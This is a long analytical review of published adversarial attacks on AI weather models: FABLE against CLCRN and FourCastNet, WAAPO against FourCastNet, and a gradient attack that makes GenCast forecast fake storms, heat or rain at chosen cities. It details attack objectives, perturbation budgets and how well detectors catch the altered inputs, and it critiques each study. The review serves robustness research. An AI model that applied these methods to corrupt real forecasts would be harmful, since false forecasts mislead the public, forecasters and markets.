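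Under the second theorem, changing the detail coefficients moves the rebuilt signal no further from the original than changing the smooth ones does, provided the total change to the detail coefficients is no larger. This follows because the Haar transform preserves distances, and it would also hold with the two types swapped. Deng and colleagues' argument for favouring detail therefore depends on an observation from experiments that attacks tend to change large coefficients more than small ones. Neither theorem shows whether a change in the detail will fool the forecast model, so the case for FABLE depends on the tests.

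### The models and data in the tests

Deng and colleagues tested FABLE on two forecast models, CLCRN and a much reduced version of FourCastNet. CLCRN used the same North American grid as in the feasibility test. They trained the reduced FourCastNet themselves, and it differs from the one anyone can download. It takes one variable as input instead of 20 and predicts 12 six-hour steps (three days) instead of one, on a global grid with points 5.625 degrees apart. That grid has 2,048 points, about 625 kilometres apart at the equator, so a "local" target on it can be the size of a large country.

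The main tests covered rain and temperature over North America, and temperature and solar radiation worldwide. They used stored data, with 4,800 samples for each North American dataset and 3,000 for each global one. The temperature targets were again 9 to 10 °C away from the original forecast. On the global grid, the researchers chose target places at random and also shifted the values at neighbouring points, by less the further away they were, so that the false forecast would look more natural.

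Deng and colleagues also report a smaller round of tests in which surface pressure replaced rain. The tests used 960 and 600 samples, which came from only 96 and 60 stretches of weather, each paired with ten targets.

The researchers compared FABLE with random noise, the three gradient attacks from the feasibility test (ALA, TAAOWPF and STPGD) and FGSM, an early attack on image classifiers that changes every input value once, by the same amount, in whichever direction helps the attack. STPGD is supposed to alter only the most influential places, but it missed the target when limited to a quarter or half of the map, so the researchers let it change three quarters.

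FABLE takes little compute to run against the reduced FourCastNet. In a speed test with 500 steps per attack, it took 113 seconds in total on one graphics card, compared with 150 seconds for ALA.

### Close to the original, but no better at the target

FABLE's altered inputs stayed closest to the real ones on all four datasets in the main tests, and again in the smaller round. The smaller round's results for North American temperature show the general pattern. Lower values are better for the attacker in every column, and all columns except the two for correlation are in standard deviations of the data.

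| Attack | In-target error | Out-target error | Average input change | Change in spatial correlation | Change in correlation over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.38 | 2.9 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| ALA | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.39 | 9.7 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| STPGD | 0.44 | 7.9 | 0.029 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Random noise | 2.21 | 288 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.154 |
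| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,355 | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.143 |

Both error columns are sums over 12 days, and the out-target error also sums over more than 1,300 places. FABLE's out-target error of 2.9 is therefore about 0.0002 standard deviations per forecast value. On this dataset, both FABLE's and ALA's attacks are local.

In the table, FABLE has slightly more error than ALA but changes the input less than half as much. The wavelets may not be the reason, because FABLE also penalizes the size of its changes and ALA does not. In a separate test of different values of $\lambda$, one intermediate setting gave FABLE an average input change of 0.0158, almost the same as ALA's 0.0156. At that setting, FABLE's in-target error (0.38), out-target error (3.3) and correlation scores (0.060 in space and 0.052 in time) were all worse than ALA's.

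This comparison is rough because the $\lambda$ test gave slightly different results from the main table at similar settings. Still, it suggests that much of FABLE's stealth comes from changing the input less. It also suggests that ALA with a simple penalty on the size of its changes might do as well, but Deng and colleagues did not test that combination.

The cap does little to hide the attack. Every attack used a cap $\epsilon$ of 2.5 standard deviations. Global temperature has a standard deviation of 21 °C, so any temperature value could move by up to 53 °C, and no weather service would accept a reading that far off. FABLE's average change in the smaller round was about 0.16 °C, far below the cap, but an average gives little indication of the largest single change, and quality checks examine single values.

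ALA is clearly a more accurate attack than FABLE on global temperature. In the main tests, FABLE's in-target error was 3.05, about five times ALA's 0.63. If the target were a single point, these summed errors would mean average misses of about 5 °C for FABLE and 1 °C for ALA at each step, but the true misses are probably smaller because the targets include neighbouring points. Deng and colleagues tuned FABLE's penalty weights on North American temperature and reused them elsewhere, which may explain part of the gap.

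ALA also had a lower out-target error than FABLE, 14.5 against 21.6. The difference matters less than it seems to, because both figures amount to 0.02 °C or less per value when spread over the roughly 24,500 forecast values outside the target. In the smaller round, FABLE had the lower error, 17.8 against 19.3.

### Rain, the case the trader cares about

FABLE does worst on rain, the variable in the Iowa scenario. Its in-target error for precipitation was 69.4, compared with 69.0 for random noise, so by this measure it came no closer than noise to the rain the attacker wanted. A trader would still prefer FABLE because it disturbed the forecast elsewhere far less.

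The targets may be part of the problem. The researchers took the false heavy rain from the top 5% of the data, which runs from 0.44 to 10.2 kilograms per square metre, and scaled the other days by the same factor. An attack that raises one day's forecast from 0.1 to 5 must also raise another day's from 0.2 to 10. CLCRN may be unable to forecast such amounts from any believable input, in which case every attack will miss by a wide margin. FABLE's limits on how it changes the input probably also keep it further from the rain targets, since the older gradient attacks came closer to them than noise did in the feasibility test.

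The share of attacks that pushed the Iowa forecast past some rainfall threshold would be more useful than the in-target error. A trader only needs the forecast to show enough rain to move the market, and the in-target error can be large even when the model forecasts a downpour.

### The solar radiation that weather cannot change

The fourth dataset is less relevant to weather than its name suggests. Deng and colleagues call the variable "total incident solar radiation", or TISR. *WeatherBench* (2020), a collection of ERA5 data for testing AI forecasts, uses the short name TISR for solar radiation arriving at the top of the atmosphere. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for short-range solar forecasts, lists TISR separately from the radiation that reaches the surface.

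TISR, the solar radiation arriving at the top of the atmosphere, depends on the sun's output and its position in the sky, which follows from the date, time and place. Clouds don't affect it because they are far below. MILES-CREDIT, a software package for AI weather models, has a module called *credit.datasets.tisr* that calculates TISR from these facts and supplies it only as an input, rather than having the model predict it. The reduced FourCastNet did predict TISR, with a mean squared error about a thirtieth of its error for temperature, both on a standardized scale.

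So the attack made a neural network mispredict something that anyone can calculate. This fairly demonstrates the network's weakness, but it isn't evidence about forecasts for solar farms, which need the radiation at the surface. It also isn't a meaningful test of stealth, because a defender could compute the correct input for every point and find any altered value by subtraction.

### Detection and false alarms

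Deng and colleagues also checked whether anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data looks like and flag exceptions, could find the altered inputs. The results are given as recall (the share of altered inputs that the detector flags) and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are altered).

One detector, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags an input as suspicious if only a few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. It caught 95% of the inputs FABLE had altered, but its precision was 0.65, so for every 95 altered inputs it caught, it also flagged about 51 clean ones.

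How bad that is depends on how many clean inputs there were:

| Clean inputs per 100 altered | Share of clean inputs flagged | Precision from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 26% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.17 |

In a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs, the detector is only modestly better than flagging every input. ECMWF starts new forecasts four times a day, so a false-alarm rate of 51% would mean about two false alarms a day. Real attacks would also be much rarer than in the test. If one input in 1,000 were altered, only about one alarm in 540 would be genuine, and forecasters would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

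The smaller round used a different detector on North American temperature. It measured the energy and disorder in each wavelet band, then passed these measurements to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal data and rebuild it. The detector flagged an input as altered if the autoencoder rebuilt its measurements unusually badly. It caught every input from TAAOWPF, STPGD, FGSM and random noise, 69% of ALA's and only 32% of FABLE's. Its precision on FABLE was 0.86, which works out to about five false alarms for every 100 altered inputs. With equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, that would be about one false alarm every five days at ECMWF's pace.

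These results imply about five false alarms per 100 altered inputs in the test with FABLE and one or fewer in the test with ALA. A detector with a fixed threshold should flag the same number of clean inputs whichever attack is tested, so the clean inputs or the detector's settings must have differed between the tests. This makes the exact gap between the two attacks uncertain. The detector's poor record against FABLE is still notable because the detector examines wavelet bands, where FABLE makes its changes.

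All of these tests involve a single variable, so the defender has less to check than a real forecast service would. In the atmosphere, temperature, pressure, humidity and wind constrain one another, and changing one without matching changes in the others could reveal the tampering. Deng and colleagues leave attacks on several variables at once to future work, and say the main difficulty is keeping the variables physically consistent.

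## Changing one variable in one region: FourCastNet over South America

Arif and colleagues published WAAPO ("Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization") in December 2025. It lets an attacker choose where the input changes and in which variables, whereas FABLE lets the attacker choose where the forecast changes. They tested WAAPO on stored ERA5 data with the full-size FourCastNet, which reads 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Deng and colleagues had used a reduced copy with one variable. In its most restricted form, WAAPO changes only the temperature two metres above the ground, and only in a box around South America.

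### Local inputs and local forecasts

A local change to the input can also change the forecast elsewhere. In the example of the two towns, suppose the attacker can change only the first input. Any change that moves the forecast for A by 2 then moves the forecast for B by 1, because the attacker cannot use the second input to cancel the effect on B. Restricting which inputs the attacker can change therefore makes it harder to keep the error in one place. An attacker may have to work within this restriction, since someone who controls one country's weather stations cannot alter readings over the Pacific.

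Research on forecast errors also separates the area where the inputs are changed from the area where the damage is measured. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) searched for the changes to the starting weather that would most damage five-day cyclone forecasts by FuXi, an AI weather model. They allowed changes across most of the western North Pacific but measured the damage only in a 10-degree square around the storm's predicted position. For these long forecasts, conditions far from the storm mattered more than conditions near it. An attacker who could alter only the data around the storm would therefore miss the most useful inputs.

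| Study | Where the input may change | Where the forecast should change |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | anywhere on the map | at chosen places |
| Pu and colleagues | western North Pacific | in a square around the storm |
| Arif and colleagues, one variable | anywhere, but only 2-metre temperature | worldwide |
| Arif and colleagues, patch | only in a box around South America | worldwide |

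### Making tomorrow look like day five

WAAPO tries to make FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast look like its 120-hour forecast. This target is a believable weather map, and because both times fall at the same hour of the day, the attack does not have to turn daytime conditions into nighttime ones. But the test is mild, because temperatures in much of tropical South America change little in four days and the attack doesn't try to produce the kind of harmful forecast a real attacker would want, such as a displaced hurricane.

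The attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(\delta) = \lVert f(x+\delta) - y^* \rVert^2 + L_{\text{extreme}} + L_{\text{rough}}$$

where $x$ is the real input, $f(x+\delta)$ the manipulated 24-hour forecast and $y^*$ the target. $L_{\text{extreme}}$ penalises any variable whose largest value exceeds a limit, and $L_{\text{rough}}$ penalises maps that are rougher than normal. Both apply to the weather states along the forecast, so no term directly limits the size of the perturbation.

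After each step, the program multiplies the perturbation by a mask, a map with ones where the attacker may change the input and zeros elsewhere. It also zeroes any change to a forbidden variable. The search repeats this process up to 1,000 times. When Arif and colleagues first restricted the search to one variable, the gradients exploded, growing so large that the search jumped around instead of settling. They fixed this by capping the gradients and adjusting the step size during the search.

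The patch's grid coordinates correspond to 85° to 35° west and 15° north to 60° south. The patch contains 60,000 grid points, about 6% of the total, and covers about 40 million square kilometres, much of it ocean. This is more than twice the area of South America.

Without the roughness penalty, the patch shows up on a map. The attack shifts temperatures inside the box, while those just outside keep their real values, so the edge appears as a line of sudden jumps. The penalty uses total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring points. Along a single row, it treats these three perturbations as follows:

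| Change at seven neighbouring points | Total variation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 | 18 |

The total variation penalty strongly discourages speckle, but along one row it is the same for a sudden jump as for a gradual rise of the same height. On a map, tapering a box-shaped change to a single peak in the middle roughly halves its total variation, because fewer rows and columns cross the highest part. With the penalty, the changes in the published maps are fainter and blend into their surroundings.

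The published limits on extreme values are puzzling. Arif and colleagues say they set each one to the largest value the variable reaches in a five-day forecast. FourCastNet expresses variables in standard deviations, so these limits should be around 3 or more, but 19 of the 20 are below 0.00001. With limits that low, the penalty would apply to every forecast, even an unaltered one.

### Why the patch attack missed its target

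The attack brought the forecast close to the target when there were no limits on what it could change. Changing only 2-metre temperature, anywhere in the world, gave a similar temperature map. Arif and colleagues report that this worked "without affecting other channels", meaning the other 19 variables. The mask keeps those variables unchanged in the input, but they may still change in the forecast because FourCastNet combines all the variables at every step.

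The patch attack worked less well. On the published map, the forecast changed only around South America, but the false temperatures there did not resemble the attacker's target. Arif and colleagues suggest that this is because of spatial mixing inside the model.

Spatial mixing is how a network combines information from different places. FourCastNet divides the map into small squares and rewrites them as a sum of waves that span the globe. It adjusts the waves, turns them back into a map and repeats the process in the next layer. In principle, a change over Brazil can therefore affect the forecast for Japan within one six-hour step, and unaltered data from Japan can dilute that change.

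In practice, trained models seem to rely mostly on nearby inputs. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone, 2026) used gradients to estimate how much each place in Europe influences FourCastNet's six-hour forecasts for five cities. Influence fell steeply with distance (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a farther place always mattered less). *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model trained on ERA5. The effects of local changes spread at physically realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate global effect because nothing in the training prevented it.

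If FourCastNet behaves similarly, mixing should mainly hurt the attack near the edge of the box. Air moving at 30 metres per second travels about 2,600 kilometres in a day, and near the equator the middle of the box is about 2,800 kilometres from its eastern and western sides. Most of what shapes the next day's temperature in the middle should therefore lie inside the box. Changing temperature worldwide did produce the intended map, so the same changes limited to the box should still have worked in its middle. Arif and colleagues could check this by measuring the error at different distances from the edge. If the attack missed by as much in the middle as at the edge, spatial mixing would be a poor explanation.

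The objective may also have contributed. It measures how well the forecast matches the target for all 20 variables across the globe, and 2-metre temperature inside the box makes up only 0.3% of those values. Most of the other values hardly respond to the patch, so they have little effect on the search. But wind and pressure over South America probably do respond, and matching them may have made the temperature match worse. An objective like FABLE's, with a target only for the chosen place, would suit this attack better.

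The results are mostly maps of a few examples. The paper reports no success rate and no measure of errors inside and outside the box like the one Deng and colleagues used. The maps show that a restricted change can disturb FourCastNet's forecast for a continent-sized region, but they don't show how often this works or that an attacker can choose the temperatures there.

### Smaller than the noise, but still large

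Arif and colleagues argue that their perturbations are hard to notice because they are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. For this noise, they take a standard deviation of 0.3 in every variable at every point, and compare total sizes:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{0.3\,\sqrt{20 \times 721 \times 1440}}$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ratio is 0.565 for the single-variable attack and 0.105 for the patch.

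These figures make the changes look smaller than they are. The noise covers 20.8 million values, while the single-variable attack changes about a million and the patch attack only 60,000. Dividing each attack's total among the values it changed gives a very different picture, taking the standard deviation of global temperature as 21 °C:

| Attack | Ratio to noise | Typical change, in standard deviations | Typical change in temperature |
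|---|---|---|---|
| 2-metre temperature, worldwide | 0.565 | 0.76 | 16 °C |
| 2-metre temperature, South American box | 0.105 | 0.59 | 12 °C |

Changes of this size would be obvious. For comparison, *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) used noise of 1.2 °C at the pressure level nearest the ground to imitate realistic measurement error. Arif and colleagues may have calculated the ratio differently from their published formula. If they compared each attack with noise on only the values it changed, the typical changes would be 3.6 °C worldwide and 0.7 °C in the box, and only the 0.7 °C changes could plausibly pass for ordinary error.

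The noise is a poor standard for stealth. At 0.3 standard deviations, it typically shifts each temperature by about 6 °C, independently of its neighbours, and a weather service would notice that at once. It is also unclear whether FourCastNet's 24-hour forecasts stay accurate with this much noise. Pathak and colleagues found that single noisy forecasts were usually less accurate than the forecast without noise. Even the average of 100 noisy forecasts was slightly less accurate for the first 48 hours, though it was more accurate after that.

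*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024) supports the broader claim that calculated changes do more damage than random ones. It reports that an untargeted attack using FGSM, the one-step method that Deng and colleagues also tested, caused larger errors in FourCastNet than random noise did.

### Warm air without matching wind and pressure

Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so in a warmer column the levels of equal pressure lie farther apart. This is a consequence of hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. The distance between two levels with pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

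$$\Delta z = \frac{R\,T}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $T$ is the average temperature of the layer in kelvins, $R$ the gas constant for dry air and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Between 1,000 and 850 hectopascals, roughly the lowest kilometre and a half of the atmosphere, each extra degree adds 4.8 metres. If the whole layer were 12 °C warmer, it would be 57 metres thicker. FourCastNet's input includes the heights of both levels, and WAAPO's single-variable attack leaves them as they were. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests for AI weather models, treats a temperature spike without a matching change in these heights as a violation of hydrostatic balance.

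But the attack changes only the temperature at two metres, and air near the ground can be much colder or warmer than the air above it. If the false heat reached up only 100 metres, the layer would need to be just 4 metres thicker, so the heights alone may not expose the attack over land. Over the sea, the false heat is harder to explain because the water largely sets the temperature of the air just above it. Pu and colleagues left surface temperature out of their perturbations because conditions such as sea temperature strongly influence it and AI models represent this link incompletely.

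ERA5's 2-metre temperature is interpolated between the surface and the lowest level of the underlying physics-based model, according to *CLLMate* (2024), a dataset for forecasting weather events. FourCastNet receives neither of these, and the next air temperature in its input is at 850 hectopascals. A weather service has the complete analysis, so it could check the 2-metre temperature more directly by recalculating it and comparing the two values. To pass this check, an attacker would also have to falsify the surface and the lowest level.

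Checking the forecast would probably work less well, because AI models partly correct an inconsistent input. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, a relationship called geostrophic balance. Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather a 100-metre dip in the height of the 500-hectopascal level, without matching changes in wind or temperature. Within three hours, the model produced winds of about 10 metres per second blowing into the dip. After six hours, they blew almost along its contours, as in real weather, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres. By the end of a 24-hour forecast, little of the imbalance might remain.

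Diggikar and colleagues saw the same kind of adjustment when they corrected only the temperature. They let four AI models run freely for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather, and then replaced the temperatures above the surface with the true ones every six hours. In a newer version of FourCastNet, this reduced the error in pressure-level heights by 19 to 40% at the latitudes they sampled. The error in west–east wind fell by only 6% near the equator but by 23 to 35% farther north. False temperatures would presumably alter the other variables too, though briefly changing the temperature at two metres is a much weaker intervention than correcting it throughout the atmosphere for a month.

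When true temperatures were inserted in the same way at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, the model eventually predicted winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this. An attacker who changes only one variable risks producing a forecast that nobody would believe, even if every inserted value is realistic.

Changing several variables together could avoid these problems, and it might also make the attack work on other models. Pu and colleagues altered temperature and wind together, using FuXi's gradients to find the most damaging combination. They then applied the same changes in WRF, a physics-based model, for 12 cyclones. In both models, the errors grew faster than those from random changes. An attacker could therefore search for damaging changes on an AI model and use them against a physics-based one, avoiding a search on the physics-based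 model itself, which Mahendran and colleagues consider infeasible. So far this applies to making a cyclone forecast as wrong as possible, which is easier than making it show a track the attacker chose.

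## Inventing extreme weather at chosen cities: the attack on GenCast

GenCast's forecasts vary from run to run, unlike FourCastNet's, so an attack on GenCast has to work whatever random noise the model draws. Imgrund and colleagues built an attack that does this, and on stored ERA5 data it made GenCast forecast near-hurricane winds, extreme heat or torrential rain at randomly chosen cities. The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at ACM CCS 2025, a leading security conference, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where all three authors work.

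### Computing a gradient through random noise

GenCast removes the noise from each 12-hour map in about 40 steps. In each step, a neural network called the denoiser takes the two latest weather states and the current noisy map, and returns a cleaner map. A two-day forecast needs four maps, so the denoiser runs about 160 times.

Computing an exact gradient would require tracing the input's effect back through all of these passes, which takes too much computing to be practical. GenCast's developers also avoid this calculation by training the denoiser on single steps. So although gradients are usually easy to compute for a neural network, this is only partly true of GenCast.

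Earlier attacks on diffusion models copied the training shortcut of picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise in a single step. This takes little compute but is unreliable, because the gradient varies a lot from one draw to the next. At a high noise level, the noisy map contains little information, so the denoiser relies on the two weather states. Changing them can then reshape the forecast, while at a low noise level the map is almost finished and the same change affects only details.

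Imgrund and colleagues use two noise levels for each 12-hour step, which keeps the calculation small but covers both situations:

1. Draw one noise level from the noisier half of the range and one from the cleaner half.
2. Start from random noise at the higher level, denoise it to the lower level, and then denoise it completely.
3. Use the result as an input for the next 12 hours, and continue until the forecast reaches two days.
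4. Compute the gradient of the attacker's goal with respect to the two starting states, and change both states slightly in the direction that helps.
5. Scale the total change back to the perturbation budget.
6. Repeat from step 1 with new noise, 50 times in all.

Each repetition takes eight passes through the denoiser instead of 160. It draws new noise each time, so a perturbation that works for only one draw gains little. The search also uses momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, and its step size shrinks from twice the budget to about a fiftieth of it. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reports a run time of 14 seconds per event for a version with a lead time of only 12 hours.

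A real attacker would have to calculate the perturbation before the weather service finished the grid. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast from earlier states as a stand-in for the grid. This would probably weaken the attack somewhat, because the difference between that forecast and the real grid is much larger than the perturbation.

The method also needs GenCast's weights, which are public. Imgrund and colleagues have reported the weakness to GenCast's developers. Google DeepMind has since announced, in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), that it was open-sourcing its newer WeatherNext model.

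### A region and a variable

The attacker's goal has two parts. One function selects a region of the forecast, and another turns the weather there into a single number for the search to minimise. In the London example, the region $R$ runs from 51° to 52° north and from 1° west to 1° east, and the number is

$$-\min_{r \in R} \sqrt{u_r^2 + v_r^2}$$

where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the eastward and northward wind at grid point $r$. The square root is the wind speed, so minimising this expression raises the lowest wind speed in the box. On the one-degree grid used in the experiments, the box contains six points. If the attacker raised the average instead, a violent gale at one point could make up for calm at the other five. Using the minimum means that the wind has to rise everywhere in the box.

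The attacker can target another place by changing the region, or forecast heat or rain by changing the variable. The search pushes the chosen number as far as the budget allows, rather than toward a set value as in Deng and colleagues' attack. This makes the task easier, but it can also produce a forecast too extreme to believe.

### What "0.1% of the measurements" means

In the experiments by Imgrund and colleagues, the attack altered the finished grid and could change every variable at every point. They write in their abstract that it changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", but that percentage is the increase in the total noise in the grid, not the share of measurements altered. Mahendran and colleagues repeat the abstract's idea when they describe an attack that needs access to very few measurements.

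The reasoning starts from the errors that every grid already contains. The background error is the error of the short forecast that data assimilation starts from. Imgrund and colleagues estimated it for each variable by running GenCast for one 12-hour step and comparing the result with the real grid. If the background error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ and the attacker adds independent changes with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, the variances add up, and the total noise is

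$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \epsilon^2}$$

The largest budget in the experiments lets the noise grow by 0.25%. Setting the expression above equal to $1.0025\,\sigma_b$ gives

$$\epsilon = \sigma_b\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.07\,\sigma_b$$

So the attacker's typical change is about 7% of the background error, nearly 30 times what "0.25%" suggests. *Guided Diffusion Sampling* reran the attack with a budget of 0.07 in normalised units, taken from the original code, which fits the larger figure, although the wording in the body of the original paper could also mean that $\epsilon$ itself is 0.25% of the background error.

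A change of this size is still small. In the thermometer example, where the short forecast had a typical error of 1 °C, it would be 0.07 °C. The patch attack on FourCastNet needed much larger changes.

The changes to each variable must also average zero across the globe. Imgrund and colleagues give the reason that an attacker who controls only a small part of the data could not shift the overall average. Meteorologists also usually assume that the errors in the grid average zero, so a shifted average would stand out. After every step, the program subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the changes and, if their standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds the budget, shrinks them:

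$$\Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = (\delta - \mu)\,\frac{\min(\epsilon, \sigma)}{\sigma}$$

For example, changes of 3, 1, −1 and 1 have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves 2, 0, −2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the budget is 0.71, the program halves them to 1, 0, −1 and 0.

This rule limits only the global mean and the global spread, so the attacker could warm one region and cool the rest of the world very slightly, which FABLE cannot do. The attacker could also confine the changes to 1% of the grid points, where they could be ten times as large as $\epsilon$, or about 0.7 times the background error. Quality checks of individual regions might detect changes that large, even if the global figures seemed normal.

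### Could one satellite do this?

Imgrund and colleagues chose the budget to represent an attacker who controls a single satellite in polar orbit. Such a satellite passes over every part of the Earth about twice a day, which gives the attacker worldwide coverage. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's data, so the average satellite should account for roughly 1% of the total observation error (their April 2025 preprint has "more than 1%"). Observation error is usually larger than background error, so they consider a limit of 0.25% of the background error conservative.

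The budget's size is a reasonable rough estimate. A 0.25% rise in standard deviation is a 0.5% rise in variance. If the 1% share also refers to variance, the attacker adds about half as much noise as the average satellite contributes.

It is less clear that one satellite could produce the right pattern. The attack requires specific changes to temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights, at two times 12 hours apart. Assimilation infers some of these variables from satellite data better than others, and blends them with readings that the attacker has not altered. A satellite that contributes 1% of the noise may not be able to produce every pattern of that size. The experiments show only that a change of about that size is enough if the attacker can shape it freely on the grid. They do not establish the conclusion in Imgrund and colleagues' slides that "One satellite is enough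 to control the forecast".

### False storms, heat and rain at 100 places

For the main test, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and assigned each a random date in 2022. The attack altered the weather states from two days before that date to try to raise wind speed, temperature or 12-hour rainfall at the city's grid point. The researchers then ran GenCast with all its denoising steps and took the median of five ensemble members. If the median crosses a threshold, at least three of the five members do, so the false event would look more likely than not to anyone reading the ensemble.

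The study used a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid of 65,160 points and about 5 million values in each weather state. It doesn't cover the quarter-degree version, which has about 16 times as many points.

To decide what counts as extreme, the researchers compared past weather with the average for the same place and day of the year. They found the largest deviation in each year, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged the result over the globe. They also describe the threshold as the top 1% of measurements at each location, but that threshold would be much lower. A 12-hour rainfall total in the top 1% occurs about seven times a year, whereas a deviation above the 99th percentile of yearly maxima occurs about once a century. For rain, *Guided Diffusion Sampling* reports a threshold of 0.067, calculated in the same way. The unit is apparently metres, which would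 make the threshold 67 millimetres above the average in 12 hours.

The attack reached all three thresholds well within the budget, on average across the cities:

| Growth in total noise | Typical change, as a share of background error | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.05% | under 3.2% | extreme rain |
| about 0.08% | about 4% | extreme wind or extreme heat |
| 0.25% | about 7% | wind up by 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C, rain by 221 mm |

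A rise of 30.7 metres per second is 111 kilometres per hour, slightly below the 119 kilometres per hour at which a tropical storm becomes a hurricane. The attack adds this to the wind speed GenCast had already forecast.

An attacker would rarely want the results in the last row. Adding 24.6 °C to a summer day in Leipzig would give around 50 °C, which forecasters would reject. The results at lower noise are more useful because they are easier to believe but still extreme enough to trigger a warning. The figures are averages, so they don't show in how many of the 100 places the attack reached the threshold at a given noise level. That success rate would matter more than the average to a trader or a hostile state interested in one city.

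The GenCast attack raised rain more easily than any other variable, whereas FABLE did worst on rain. FABLE had to match exact amounts, while the GenCast attack only had to make the total at one point as large as possible. The GenCast result is more worrying in the Iowa scenario, because any false forecast of heavy enough rain would serve the trader's purpose.

### Two rival attacks and a test of the parts

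Imgrund and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones that use a single noise level. AdvDM comes from research on image generators, where artists can use it to stop a model from imitating their work. DP-Attacker targets diffusion models that control robots. It should suit GenCast better than AdvDM does, because those models also produce a sequence of steps.

Neither older attack reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the largest budget, though DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. The gap between the new attack and the older ones widened as the budget grew and was widest for rain.

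An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes, suggests why. The researchers ran it on 200 of their 1,500 combinations of targets. The table shows the effect on the forecast as a percentage of the full attack's effect.

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No momentum or shrinking steps | 89% | 93% | 54% |
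| One noise level instead of two | 59% | 72% | 34% |
| Neither improvement | 56% | 63% | 18% |

The second noise level matters most for all three variables. Momentum and shrinking steps add little for wind and temperature, but without them the attack loses almost half its effect on rain. Rain is patchy, and heavy rain at a single grid point probably depends more on the random noise than the temperature there does. If so, the search needs more averaging to find changes that raise rainfall in most runs.

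Even without either improvement, the attack has more than half of its full effect on wind and temperature. GenCast's randomness therefore offers only partial protection, and most of that protection depends on the attacker using a poor approximation.

### Why cities near the equator are easier targets

The attack needed more noise, on average, to make GenCast forecast extreme weather at cities farther from the equator. The trend is statistically significant but modest, and even the hardest locations required less noise than the maximum allowed.

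Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the grid is the cause. Its points are evenly spaced in degrees of latitude and longitude, so they crowd together towards the poles. At 60° north, neighbouring points on the same latitude are half as far apart as at the equator. The variance budget counts every grid point equally, whatever area it represents, so warming a patch of air of a given size by 1°C uses twice as much of the budget at 60° north as at the equator. The researchers suggest a grid with points evenly spaced by distance, though they expect this to fix only the imbalance between latitudes.

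The thresholds could also explain part of the trend. They are global averages, so the attack had to add the same amount of rain in Leipzig as in Ho Chi Minh City, where such downpours are more common. For temperature, the effect should go the other way, because large deviations are more unusual near the equator. The published trend combines all three variables, so it can't separate these explanations. Plotting each variable on its own, with thresholds calculated for each place, would help.

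### Detecting the extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues also asked whether a defender could notice that the grid had become noisier. They used a chi-square test for variance and gave the defender unrealistic advantages. The defender knows exactly how much natural noise to expect, and this amount never changes. For $n$ values, with $\bar{x}_i$ for the value in the grid and $x_i$ for the true value, the test adds up the squared errors:

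$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(\bar{x}_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

Without an attack, $T$ is close to $n$, with random variation of about $\sqrt{2n}$. An attack raises the average of $T$ to $n(1+\epsilon^2/\sigma_b^2)$. The defender sounds an alarm if $T$ is higher than chance would easily explain.

For each target, the researchers estimated the smallest amount of noise that would produce an extreme forecast, even if that amount exceeded the usual maximum. They then calculated how often the test would catch that much noise.

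| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95% | 46% | 95% |
| The new attack | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

These results support the larger reading of the noise budget. DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures within the 0.25% limit on average, but the test caught it 46% of the time. If the changes had been only 0.25% of the background error, they would have raised the variance by about six parts per million. Chance alone moves the measured variance by about 100 times as much, even when it is measured across all 5 million values in a weather state.

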